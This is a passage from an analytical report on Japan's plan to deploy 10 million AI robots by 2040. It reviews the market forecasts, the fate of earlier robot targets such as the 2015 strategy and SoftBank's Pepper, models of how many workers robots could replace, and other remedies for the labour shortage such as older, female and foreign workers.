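The sales goal is based on a single forecast. SEISANZAI Japan reported in March that the government's growth strategy council expected the world market to expand rapidly around 2030 and reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040. METI's slides cite the consulting firm McKinsey as the source and define the market as robots such as humanoids, four-legged machines and mobile arms. They do not give the number of robots, their average price or the range of uncertainty, and it is unclear whether the total includes software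 and maintenance.

At 3 million yen per robot, 60 trillion yen would buy 20 million robots a year, about 33 times the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. Japan's 2.9 million would be 14 percent of that total. This is a high share for Japan, which bought 6 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, though its aging population gives it a stronger reason to buy robots than most countries have.

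The forecast of 60 trillion yen in 2040 is not impossible. If makers sold 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, as Bank of America expects, at 3 million yen each, the market would be worth 3.6 trillion yen and would have to grow by about 32 percent a year to reach the forecast. In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast a much smaller market, with humanoid sales of $38 billion, or about 6 trillion yen, in 2035. Sales would then have to grow tenfold in five years to reach 60 trillion yen.

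The ministries need cheap robots to reach 10 million, but lower prices shrink the market in yen unless sales rise enough to compensate. At 1 million yen each, the world would have to buy 60 million robots a year to spend 60 trillion yen. That is about 100 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

Japan's makers would also have to grow very quickly even if the forecast is right. They produced industrial robots worth 0.95 trillion yen in 2025. Sales of 20 trillion would be about 21 times that, which would require growth of roughly 23 percent a year for 15 years. If the world market reached only 20 trillion yen, a 30 percent share would be worth 6 trillion. That would still be a large new industry for Japan, and users there could still install 10 million robots, many of them foreign.

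## What became of Japan's earlier robot targets

In 2015, Japan's government aimed to increase the market for robots outside manufacturing twentyfold by 2020.

The goal was part of the *New Robot Strategy* (Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, 2015), a five-year plan from Shinzo Abe's government. Officials wanted Japan to lead the world in using robots and hoped to attract enough private money for a robot program worth 100 billion yen. The table lists the main goals, using the Japanese original (内閣官房, 2015) for the fields it covers in detail.

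| Field | Goal for 2020 | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Robots for manufacturing | Market of 1.2 trillion yen | 600 billion yen |
| Robots for all other fields | Market of 1.2 trillion yen | 60 billion yen |
| Assembly work | Robots do 25 percent at large firms and 10 percent at smaller ones | 10 percent at large firms |
| Picking, sorting and checking goods | Robots in about 30 percent of operations | Almost none |
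| Elder care | Care robot market of 50 billion yen | Not given |
| Construction | Digital construction methods in 30 percent of work | Not given |
| Infrastructure | Sensors, robots and similar tools for 20 percent of important or aging structures | Not given |
| Disaster response | Remote-controlled work as efficient as work with people on site | Not given |
| Farming and food | At least 20 new robot models, and self-driving tractors in the fields | Not given |

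The provisional English translation mistakenly gives the manufacturing figures as 60 and 120 billion yen. *ロボットオリンピックで金メダルは取れるのか* (Hironaka, 2015), an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, gives the correct figures of 600 billion and 1.2 trillion yen.

The ministries reviewed the plan in their 2026 strategy but did not report results for any of these goals, though other statistics show how some turned out.

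### The robot market in 2020

Factory robot shipments grew by 32 percent from 2014 to 2020, far short of the government's plan to double them. According to the Japan Robot Association, makers shipped robots worth 590 billion yen in 2014, close to the government's starting point, and 781 billion yen in 2020.

The pandemic explains little of this shortfall. The association's yearly figures peaked at 932 billion yen in 2018 and fell by 14 percent in 2019, before the virus spread. They fell only another 3 percent in 2020, partly because Chinese customers bought more in the second half of the year, according to the association's annual report, *2020年度 事業報告書* (2021). In 2025, production was still below the goal for 2020.

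The goal was also a poor measure of how many robots Japan was using, because the shipments included exports. Almost four-fifths of the growth between 2014 and 2020 came from sales abroad. Makers could have met the goal without easing Japan's labor shortage.

Domestic demand fell short of an independent forecast too. In *ロボット産業市場の現状について* (2017), a regional research institute in central Japan predicted that the domestic market for industrial robots would grow by 54 percent between 2015 and 2020. JARA's figures for domestic shipments, which cover more than the institute's, rose by less than 4 percent over that period. In 2019 they had been 27 percent above the 2015 level, so in this case the pandemic did contribute to the shortfall.

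The goal for robots outside manufacturing required the market to grow about 65 percent a year for six years. Hironaka pointed out at the time that this new market would have to become twice as large as the existing one for industrial robots. The closest available figure for the outcome is from METI's market data for 2022, which imply that Japanese makers sold roughly 330 billion yen of service robots worldwide, including drones. That is a little over a quarter of the goal, two years after the deadline. The comparison is rough because the data include Japanese makers' sales abroad and exclude foreign robots sold in Japan.

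### Farms, care homes and construction sites

Farming came closest to its goal. The agriculture ministry (農林水産省) counted 11 new robot models by fiscal 2017, 14 by 2018 and 18 by 2019, each time slightly more than planned. Kubota began limited sales of a self-driving tractor in 2017, and other makers followed.

But this was an easy goal to meet. The ministry collected the numbers by asking machinery makers, and a model counted regardless of how many units farmers bought. The 2015 plan also cited an estimate that the potential market for robots in farming, forestry and fishing would grow from about 1 billion yen in 2012 to 120 billion in 2020, but the count of eighteen models doesn't show how much of that market developed.

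Construction seems to have done well on government projects. The land ministry reported that contractors used digital methods on about 80 percent of the suitable projects it ran itself in fiscal 2020. These methods include drone surveys and excavators that guide the driver's movements, so the figure does not mean that robots did most of the work. The figure also excludes private building sites and many small local projects.

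The care goals covered sales, attitudes and health. The 50-billion-yen market target was an estimate of potential demand, based on the growing need for care and the hope that robots would become better and cheaper. Officials also wanted 80 percent of people to be willing to use robots when caring for someone, up from 59.8 percent, and 80 percent to want them when receiving care, up from 65.1 percent. The health goal was to eliminate situations in which moving a patient puts a care worker at high risk of back pain.

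In 2015, officials wrote that a humanoid able to do a care worker's job would obviously be too expensive for care homes. They favored cheap devices with only the functions staff needed. The current plan for 700,000 care robots depends on AI and mass production making such humanoids affordable.

### Forecasts that became goals

The 2015 goals were modest compared with some earlier forecasts. In 2001 the Japan Robot Association forecast a robot market of about 3 trillion yen in 2010 and 8 trillion in 2025, with robots for everyday life as the largest part. Sony had launched its robot dog AIBO in 1999 and Honda its walking humanoid ASIMO in 2000, and useful household robots seemed the natural next step. According to the 2015 plan, the whole market was still only about 660 billion yen, less than a quarter of the association's forecast for 2010.

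In 2010 the state research agency NEDO made a new forecast for 2020: 1.26 trillion yen for manufacturing robots, 1.02 trillion for service robots and 0.12 trillion for robots in farming, forestry and fishing. In 2015 a government plan set goals of 1.2 trillion yen each for manufacturing and for everything else. The plan cites NEDO's forecast as a source for its farming estimate, and officials probably used it for the main goals too.

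If so, they turned an optimistic forecast into a policy goal without first working out who would buy the robots. The 2026 sales goal also started from a market forecast.

Research continued in the meantime. NEDO's history of public robot programs includes a project to bring life-support robots into practical use from 2009 to 2013 and one on unmanned disaster response in 2011 and 2012. Japan also led work on ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots that took effect in 2014. This work produced prototypes and rules, but no large market followed.

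### How Pepper lost its customers

SoftBank's Pepper is the best-known commercial failure of this period. The company presented the humanoid in June 2014 and began selling it to the public a year later for 198,000 yen. The first 1,000 units sold out in a minute. Pepper stood about 1.2 meters tall, moved on wheels, had a tablet on its chest and could hold simple conversations. Its hands were suitable for gesturing but not for carrying plates or lifting people.

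Pepper's low price was misleading because monthly charges brought its three-year cost to more than a million yen. Businesses could rent one for 55,000 yen a month. At a labor cost of 1,500 yen an hour, the robot had to save about 37 hours of work a month, or more than an hour a day, to cover the rent.

Pepper rarely had a job that could save much. Shops and banks used it to greet customers and answer simple questions, and many visitors came to see it because it was new. Once they were used to it, they could get the same information from a sign or a phone. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that a funeral company had planned to have Pepper chant Buddhist scriptures but gave up after it kept breaking down in practice runs.

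SoftBank stopped producing its Pepper robot in August 2020, after its contract manufacturer had built about 27,000 of them, according to Reuters. Its robotics business put more effort into machines that clean floors and carry food. These are far less ambitious, but they do work that employers already pay people to do.

Pepper matters to the present strategy because SoftBank had already done much of what the ministries now propose. It paid for development, arranged mass production, kept the initial price low, offered monthly rental and invited outside developers to write software. Many of the customers it attracted did not stay. Guaranteed demand can help a maker through the expensive early years only if the robot becomes useful before the guarantee ends.

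### The 2019 plan and robot-friendly buildings

The government's next plan, the 2019 Plan for Promoting Social Change through Robots, put more emphasis on the places where robots work. Its main idea was to make these places "robot-friendly". If a robot has trouble opening doors, for example, a building owner can install automatic doors that respond to its signal, which may be cheaper than giving every robot an arm.

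The same approach works for products and processes. Food makers can use trays that are easier to grip, and shops can exchange product data in a common format. This policy led to the recent project to develop robots that fill lunch trays. In 2022 companies set up an association for robot-friendly buildings, which publishes standards for connecting robots to elevators.

The 2015 plan already included part of the idea, under the name "robot barrier-free society". Officials had also called for wider use of a standard 1,100-millimeter-square pallet, so that robots could load and unload goods without adjusting to each company's equipment.

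In their 2026 review, the ministries (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議) count the robot-friendly trials among the successes of past policy. They also say the earlier plans brought companies, universities and officials together and established that robot adoption depends on rules and surroundings as well as machines. Yet the new roadmaps still list connections to elevators and doors as problems to solve in hotels and offices. A standard helps only once building owners install equipment that follows it, and they have little reason to pay for that before tenants have robots.

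### The government's explanation

The ministries give two main reasons why robots did not spread as much as they had hoped. First, Japan did not build up enough system integrators for work that was hard to automate. Few firms could design, start up, maintain and keep improving an installation, and the industry did not share enough standard parts and practical knowledge. Second, the government did not create enough demand for makers to keep production and services running. Companies ran trials, but these rarely led to mass production or everyday use.

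Both explanations are plausible, but neither problem was new. In 2015 officials called for immediate measures against a shortage of integrators "in quality and quantity". They said integrators mostly served large car and electronics companies, and that serving smaller customers would require a different business model. They wanted more than 1,000 compatible hardware products and an integration market that grew faster than robot sales. They also knew that service companies had little idea what robots could do, and that robot makers had little idea what those companies needed.

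So the government had understood the problem but chose remedies that were too weak. It paid for feasibility studies and trials, brought robot makers and users together, and planned to publish about 30 good examples from manufacturing each year. These measures can persuade a manager to try a robot, but they do not give a maker enough orders to keep a factory open.

Mori's independent study for a machine-industry research institute, *ロボット産業を取り巻く近況* (2020), puts more weight on the robots themselves. In the year the plan was due to end, Mori found that Japan was trying out more robots but had not had the promised "robot revolution". Many new robots never found a large market, and their makers gave up within a few years.

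Mori's explanation is that industrial robots developed in places where everything has a fixed position and no people are nearby. Engineers still lacked a settled theory of how to control robots that touch people and work in changing surroundings. Makers could make a factory arm safe beside workers by slowing it down, but its speed was what made it valuable. Mobile robots had become good at finding their way but could still do little on arrival. A care robot could reach a resident who had fallen and send pictures, but it could not help them up.

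The ministries' review mentions difficult tasks only in connection with integrators, which makes the shortfall look more organizational than it was. Demand was weak partly because the robots' abilities were limited. Even if a better integrator had connected Pepper to a shop's computer system, the robot would still have lacked useful hands.

Sales of collaborative robots, arms that can work near people without a fence, point to another weakness. Mori reports that Universal Robots, a Danish company founded in 2005, had become the leader in small collaborative robots and was selling actively in Japan. Japanese firms added their own grippers, sensors and software to its arms because the system was easy to extend and available worldwide. Japan's robot makers had entered the field early but were slow to bring out competitive products. So some customers and integrators were ready to use these robots,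 but a foreign maker served them better. The market was still small, though, with collaborative robots making up only 3.24 percent of industrial robots shipped worldwide in 2018.

### Where robots did spread

Japan's main success was in factory robots. Carmakers and electronics companies installed them rapidly from 1980, and by 1990 Japan had more than 270,000 in use. In 2012 it still had roughly 300,000, or 23 percent of the world total, and Japanese manufacturers held about half the world robot market by value.

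The customers did much to make this possible. A car company could order hundreds of welding robots, have its own engineers install them, and run the same production line for years. It could also arrange the factory around the robots, fencing them off and keeping parts in the same place. The savings were easy to calculate because each robot repeated one job all day. Japanese workers had less reason to resist than workers in many other countries, since large firms usually moved them to other jobs instead of dismissing them.

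The government helped mainly by making purchases less risky. In 1980 robot makers and insurance companies founded a leasing company, Japan Robot Lease, which had access to cheap loans from a state bank. Smaller firms could rent a robot instead of paying the full price upfront. The scheme worked because the robots were already useful, so cheaper finance was enough to persuade more buyers.

Mobile carrier robots took longer to develop. Mori notes that factories have used driverless carts since the 1980s, when the carts followed magnetic tape on the floor. Better sensors and mapping software later let them plan their own routes and drive around people. Makers could earn money from the simple version for decades while they developed the better one.

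Restaurant delivery robots spread much faster. Skylark put its 3,000 cat-faced robots into about 2,100 restaurants in little more than a year. A worker loads the trays in the kitchen and the customer usually takes the food off, so the robot needs no hands. The restaurants have mostly level floors and similar layouts, and one company could place a very large order. Skylark reported that its staff walked 42 percent fewer steps and cleared tables 35 percent faster, but these figures do not show how many working hours the robots saved.

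The 2015 plan had recommended using robots for this kind of work, carrying dishes and cleaning in restaurants and hotels. Officials had picked a promising task, although a Chinese maker got Skylark's order. The case supports the ministries' current decision to start with tasks that involve moving things. It is less encouraging for small factories and care homes, which rarely have identical workplaces or a single buyer who can order thousands of robots.

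### What is different this time

AI is the biggest change. The 2015 plan already described deep learning and robots that would learn for themselves, but it also repeated a warning not to expect a dramatic leap in the medium term. Newer robots can handle some unfamiliar objects, which addresses part of Mori's criticism, but they still have the kinds of weaknesses that made earlier customers lose interest.

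Japan's labor shortage is worse than it was in 2015 by some measures but not all. There were about 120 job openings for every 100 applicants in 2015, about the same as in October 2026, while unemployment was 3.4 percent, a point higher than now. The working-age population was 79.0 million in 2013 and has kept shrinking. The 2015 plan projected that Japan would need about 2.5 million care workers by 2025, some 350,000 more than it had in fiscal 2022. Employers have a stronger reason to buy robots than they did a decade ago, though labor was already scarce in 2015.

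The ministries also promise to plan supply and demand together, instead of testing robots first and looking for buyers afterwards. The 2015 plan also promised cooperation between makers and users, so the new element is the repeat orders the ministries hope to secure. The 10.5 trillion yen of spending foreseen for physical AI by fiscal 2040 is about 100 times that of the 2015 program, although both figures include private money.

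The new approach will look much like the old one until large customers sign contracts. Companies are again testing humanoids in hospitals for a few days, and the ministries again plan to fund trials before full deployment. A useful early sign would be the number of customers who buy more robots after a subsidized trial ends. The earlier plans used counts of new models and published examples, which could keep rising even if every customer returned the robots.

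The 2015 plan also had a shorter deadline of five years, so many of the people who set its goals were still around when it failed. The deadline for 10 million robots is 14 years away, so the yearly reviews matter more, especially in fields with no figure for 2030.

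## How much of the shortage 10 million robots could fill

Japan's government has not published a figure for how many workers an AI robot can replace. The 10 million robots would each have to replace 1.1 workers on average to close the gap of 11 million workers that Recruit Works projects for 2040.

### METI's index of replaceable work

METI came closest to converting robots into an equivalent number of workers in October 2025, when it showed its expert panel an index of how far AI and robots could take over each type of job by 2040. The method comes from a Swiss research group, which compared the abilities that about 1,000 jobs require with what robots can do and how mature each robot function is. METI rated an occupation "high" if it scored 0.95 or above and "low" if it scored below 0.85.

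Office, sales, service, factory, transport, construction, cleaning and carrying jobs all scored high on the index. Excluding office jobs, these occupations employed about 35 million people in 2024. METI itself projects that AI, robots and better-trained staff will do the work of only about 2 million people in 2040, so the index is unlikely to mean that robots will replace 95 percent of these workers.

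The ratings apply to firms with about 500 employees, and most Japanese employers are much smaller. Care workers are also in the top group because they count as service workers, even though lifting, bathing and dressing people are among the hardest tasks in the roadmaps.

The 2 million figure is more useful than the index. Even if 10 million robots did the work of all 2 million workers, each would replace only a fifth of a worker. This is a rough inference, because METI has not said how many robots its projection assumes.

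### From robots to workers

A job consists of many tasks, and a robot usually takes over only some of them. It may also be slower than a person but run for longer, and someone has to look after it. A simple formula combines these effects:

**Workers replaced = robots × (robot hours ÷ worker hours) × relative speed × share of time in useful work − support staff**

Robot hours are the hours a robot is available for work each year. The average worker in Japan works about 1,600 hours a year, so a robot available for 3,200 hours has twice as many. Relative speed is how much a robot gets done in an hour compared with a person. Useful work is work that a person would otherwise have to do, which excludes waiting, driving empty, failed attempts and cleaning a floor that is already clean. Support staff supervise, rescue and repair the robots.

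The ministries have not published working hours or speeds for AI robots, so the three cases below use assumed values for both. Each case also assumes that all 10 million robots are operating in 2040.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hours per year | 2,000 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| Robot hours ÷ worker hours | 1.25 | 2 | 3 |
| Speed relative to a person | 30% | 50% | 80% |
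| Share of time in useful work | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Workers replaced per robot, before support | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| Robots per support worker | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| **Workers replaced by 10 million robots** | **1.0 million** | **3.6 million** | **14.2 million** |

In the middle case, a robot works two shifts at half a person's speed, so it would match one worker if it were always busy. It does useful work only 40 percent of that time, so it replaces 0.4 workers. Ten million robots would do the work of 4 million people, but 400,000 people would have to support them.

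The middle case would fill about a third of the gap that Recruit Works projects. The high case would more than close it, but only if the robots work three times as many hours as people, at nearly the same speed, and have enough to do. The results vary so much because the factors multiply, and slow robots usually also fail more often.

Support staff matter most when robots perform poorly, and in the low case they offset a third of the labor saved. If each support worker in that case could look after only five robots instead of 20, Japan would need 2 million support workers to save the labor of 1.5 million people. The 400,000 support workers in the middle case would also add to the demand for technical staff, and METI already expects a large shortage of them.

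The average number of workers replaced per robot can hide big differences between robots. If half the fleet is small carts and floor cleaners that each replace 0.2 workers, the other half would have to replace two workers each for the average to reach 1.1.

In elder care, each of 700,000 robots would have to replace about 0.8 workers to fill the shortage of 570,000. At the middle case's net rate of 0.36, they would replace 252,000, or 44 percent of the shortage. That may be too high, because care work is concentrated at certain times of day. A robot that serves meals for four and a half hours a day, every day of the year, works about as many hours as one employee. If it works at half a person's speed, it replaces half a worker, even if it never fails or needs help. It could clean at other times, but not in rooms where residents are sleeping.

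METI has suggested judging uses of robots by the hours of work they replace, but has published only examples of tasks. Recording hours, speed and human interventions for the first few thousand robots would show fairly quickly which of the three cases is closest to reality.

### What robots did to jobs in Japanese factories

The formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) reports that it changed in Japanese factories between 1978 and 2017.

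The researchers calculated a robot price for each industry from the Japan Robot Association's shipment records, which list the number and value of robots by industry and task. They based each price on the kinds of robots the industry used at the start. Makers of cars and other transport equipment relied heavily on welding robots, whose price fell a lot. Electronics makers mostly used assembly robots, whose price fell less.

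The researchers found that employment did better in industries whose robots became much cheaper, which suggests that robots created more jobs than they destroyed. When the price of robots fell by 1 percent, industries used 1.54 percent more robots and employed 0.44 percent more people.

Strong demand for cars could have affected both robot prices and employment, so the researchers also used export prices, which depend less on demand in Japan. They repeated the analysis without the car and electrical machinery industries, and left out each type of robot in turn. The main result still held. The study appeared in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2024.

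They also compared local labor markets, the areas within which people commute. One additional robot per 1,000 workers raised local employment by 2.2 percent, or 22 jobs per robot. A similar study of the United States by Acemoglu and Restrepo found a fall of 1.6 percent. In a column for RIETI, a research institute linked to METI, the researchers pointed out that Japan is unusual because its factories adopted robots very early and bought them from domestic makers.

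The local estimate of 22 jobs per robot cannot apply to the present plan, because 10 million robots would then create 220 million jobs, more than Japan has people. The studies cover factory robots, mostly at a time when factories had few of them, and each robot's effect on jobs may change as robots become more common.

Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) used different robot data and found no clear relationship between robots and total employment in a region, but a positive relationship between robots and manufacturing employment. A study of Germany that they cite found that robots reduced factory employment but increased employment in services.

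The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) noted that there is much less evidence from services. The studies of nursing homes also found more staff in homes with robots, but most of those robots were simple devices.

### Why robots can create vacancies

Suppose a factory has 100 workers and robots take over a fifth of the work on each product. It then needs only 80 people to make the same amount. But its costs are lower, so it can cut prices and sell more. If sales rise by 25 percent, it needs 100 workers again, and if they rise by 40 percent, it needs 112.

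Adachi and colleagues describe the same two effects in their model. Robots take over some of workers' tasks, which reduces employment, but they also lower costs, which expands production and can increase employment. The second effect is larger when customers respond strongly to lower prices. Kawaguchi concludes that a new technology adds jobs only if higher productivity leads to enough extra production.

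This is good news for workers who fear losing their jobs, but a problem for a plan to relieve a labor shortage. The factory with 40 percent higher sales has robots and is looking for 12 more people. Japan produces more, which serves the strategy's goal of economic growth, but the number of vacancies has not fallen.

The effect will probably be weaker in the fields the ministries most want to help. A car factory can sell to the whole world, while a rural supermarket has fewer and fewer customers. Nursing homes are almost full and cannot set their own fees. Where the amount of work is roughly fixed, robots should reduce the need for workers more directly.

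The labor market has also changed. Japan's working-age population grew until the mid-1990s, so for much of the period studied, expanding factories could find new staff. In the 2030s that will be harder, and many robots will do jobs nobody has applied for. An employer that cannot fill a job can use a robot to maintain production without dismissing or hiring anyone.

### Where the robots go and where workers are missing

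The planned robots match the forecast shortages only partly.

| Field | Robots planned by 2040 | Forecast shortage in 2040 | Workers each robot would have to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 10 million | 2.6 million on-site workers across the economy (METI) | 0.3 |
| Logistics | 1.6 million | 1 million drivers and other transport workers (Recruit Works) | 0.6 |
| Elder care | 0.7 million | 0.57 million care workers (health ministry) | 0.8 |
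| Farming, forestry and fishing | No figure | 1.1 million on-site workers (METI) | Unknown |

Logistics needs a lower ratio than elder care, but many of its robots would work in warehouses, while many of the missing workers are drivers. A robot that loads pallets can shorten a driver's wait but can't drive the truck, and the strategy does not directly cover self-driving vehicles. METI's forecast shortage of 2.6 million on-site workers across all fields already accounts for some automation, so the robots included in that forecast cannot reduce the shortage further.

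Large firms have an advantage in nearly every field because they can keep robots busy and spread setup costs. In METI's index, robots make economic sense at firms with about 500 employees. *AI・ロボット技術と生産構造の変化* (Fukao, Matsuo and Yoshino, 2025) also accounts for firm size when estimating how AI and robots will replace labor. A member of METI's strategy panel said at a February 2026 meeting that construction robots must suit the size of the site and cost less than the workers they replace, according to the minutes.

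Experts on the earlier panel told METI that past policies had done little to spread robots among small firms. In June 2025, METI's robot policy office described a vicious circle in regional economies. Understaffed companies have no time to improve productivity, so they cannot offer attractive jobs. People move away, fewer children are born, and hiring becomes even harder. Many managers also do not know where to start.

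One person might support 25 robots in a single warehouse, but far fewer if each robot is in a different village. The ministries note that security companies have trouble providing specialist technicians for their robots nationwide.

Robots in cities could still help the countryside if the workers they replaced moved there, but few are likely to. Robots could also worsen rural shortages if city employers used them to expand and attracted even more workers from rural areas.

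A rural robot may still be worth more than the fraction of a worker's job it does. If a village shop needs three workers but can fill only two and a half of those jobs, a robot that does the missing half could keep the shop open. The ministries could make this happen more often by giving small rural employers priority for shared robots and monthly rentals, even if that meant installing fewer robots in total.

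### Older workers, foreign workers and office staff

Robots are one of several ways to fill the gap, and some of the others are already well under way.

| Remedy | Possible size by 2040 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Older people in work | 5.2 million more workers | Under way |
| Women in work | About 1.9 million between JILPT's low and high cases | Under way |
| Foreign workers | 4.3 million more, to meet JICA's estimate of need | Recently about 270,000 a year |
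| Office workers who change jobs | Up to 4.4 million | Depends on AI, retraining and pay |
| Higher pay | No separate estimate | Can start at once |
| 10 million robots | 1.0 to 14.2 million, middle case 3.6 million | Mostly in the late 2030s |

The rows overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. METI already assumes in its forecast that more women and older people will work, and anyone who moves to a better-paid job appears in more than one row.

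Older people could make the largest contribution from within Japan. METI showed its panel a projection, based on JILPT's figures, in which the number of workers aged 65 and over rises from 9.14 million to 14.34 million by 2040. More than a third of people that age would have a job, compared with about a quarter now. Total employment would stay at about 67 million even as the working-age population fell by 12 million. The projection is optimistic, because its total for employment is close to JILPT's high case.

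Some of these workers would work part-time, and two people who work 800 hours a year supply as much labor as one who works 1,600. Many could not do heavy work in construction or care. Robots could help without replacing anyone. For example, a 68-year-old may be able to stay in a warehouse job if a machine does the lifting.

The figure for women is a rough calculation. About 19 million women will be aged 30 to 59 in 2040, and the share who work or look for work is ten percentage points higher in JILPT's high case than in its low case. Many women already have jobs, so longer hours for them may matter as much as new workers.

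The Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), the government's development aid agency, estimated in 2024 that Japan would need 6.88 million foreign workers in 2040 to meet its growth target. It expected 5.91 million to be available, leaving a shortage of 970,000. Japan had 2.57 million foreign workers in October 2025, about 268,000 more than a year earlier. To reach 6.88 million by 2040, it would have to add about 287,000 a year, slightly more than it added in the past year.

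Japan could therefore reach this level of immigration at close to the present pace, if it remains attractive to foreign workers and voters accept it. Other aging countries will compete for the same workers. In April 2027, a new training and employment program will replace the much-criticized Technical Intern Training Program and make it easier for foreign workers to change employers. That should improve their conditions, but some may leave rural employers for better-paid jobs in cities.

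Immigration could also narrow the gap of 11 million considerably. That figure is based on a 2017 population projection with net immigration of about 69,000 foreigners a year, far below the level of recent years.

AI software could free office workers for other jobs, but surveys from 2025 show only small savings. In *人工知能・ロボット利用と生産性効果のダイナミクス*, Morikawa (2025) found that 34 percent of machinery industry workers used AI at work, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Those users applied it to about 12 percent of their work and reported an efficiency gain of about 20 percent. If that gain applies to the tasks done with AI, the industry saved about 0.8 percent of its labor. The same rate among Japan's 14.2 million office workers would free the equivalent of about 116,000 workers.

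AI has improved greatly since then, so the savings are probably much larger now. Office work may therefore become easier to automate than physical work, which would add to Japan's surplus of clerks while leaving it short of builders. METI's forecast surplus of 4.4 million office workers is larger than the middle-case estimate for robots, but it would fill vacancies only if many clerks changed jobs.

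Higher pay could persuade some workers to move, and it can take effect long before robots are ready. But some married part-time workers keep their annual income below 1.3 million yen so that they don't have to pay their own social insurance contributions. At 1,200 yen an hour they can work 1,083 hours a year, but at 1,500 yen only 867. A raise can therefore reduce the hours they work unless the government changes the limit.

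Robots will contribute little at first. At the middle case's rate, the 347,000 robots planned by 2030 would replace about 125,000 workers, less than half the number of foreign workers Japan added in the year to October 2025. They would fill less than 4 percent of the 3.4 million-worker gap that Recruit Works projects for 2030. If the number of robots then grows 40 percent a year, the roughly 1.9 million in use in 2035 would replace about 700,000 workers. The robots added in 2040 alone could replace another million, if they work as well as the middle case assumes and employers can find people to install them.
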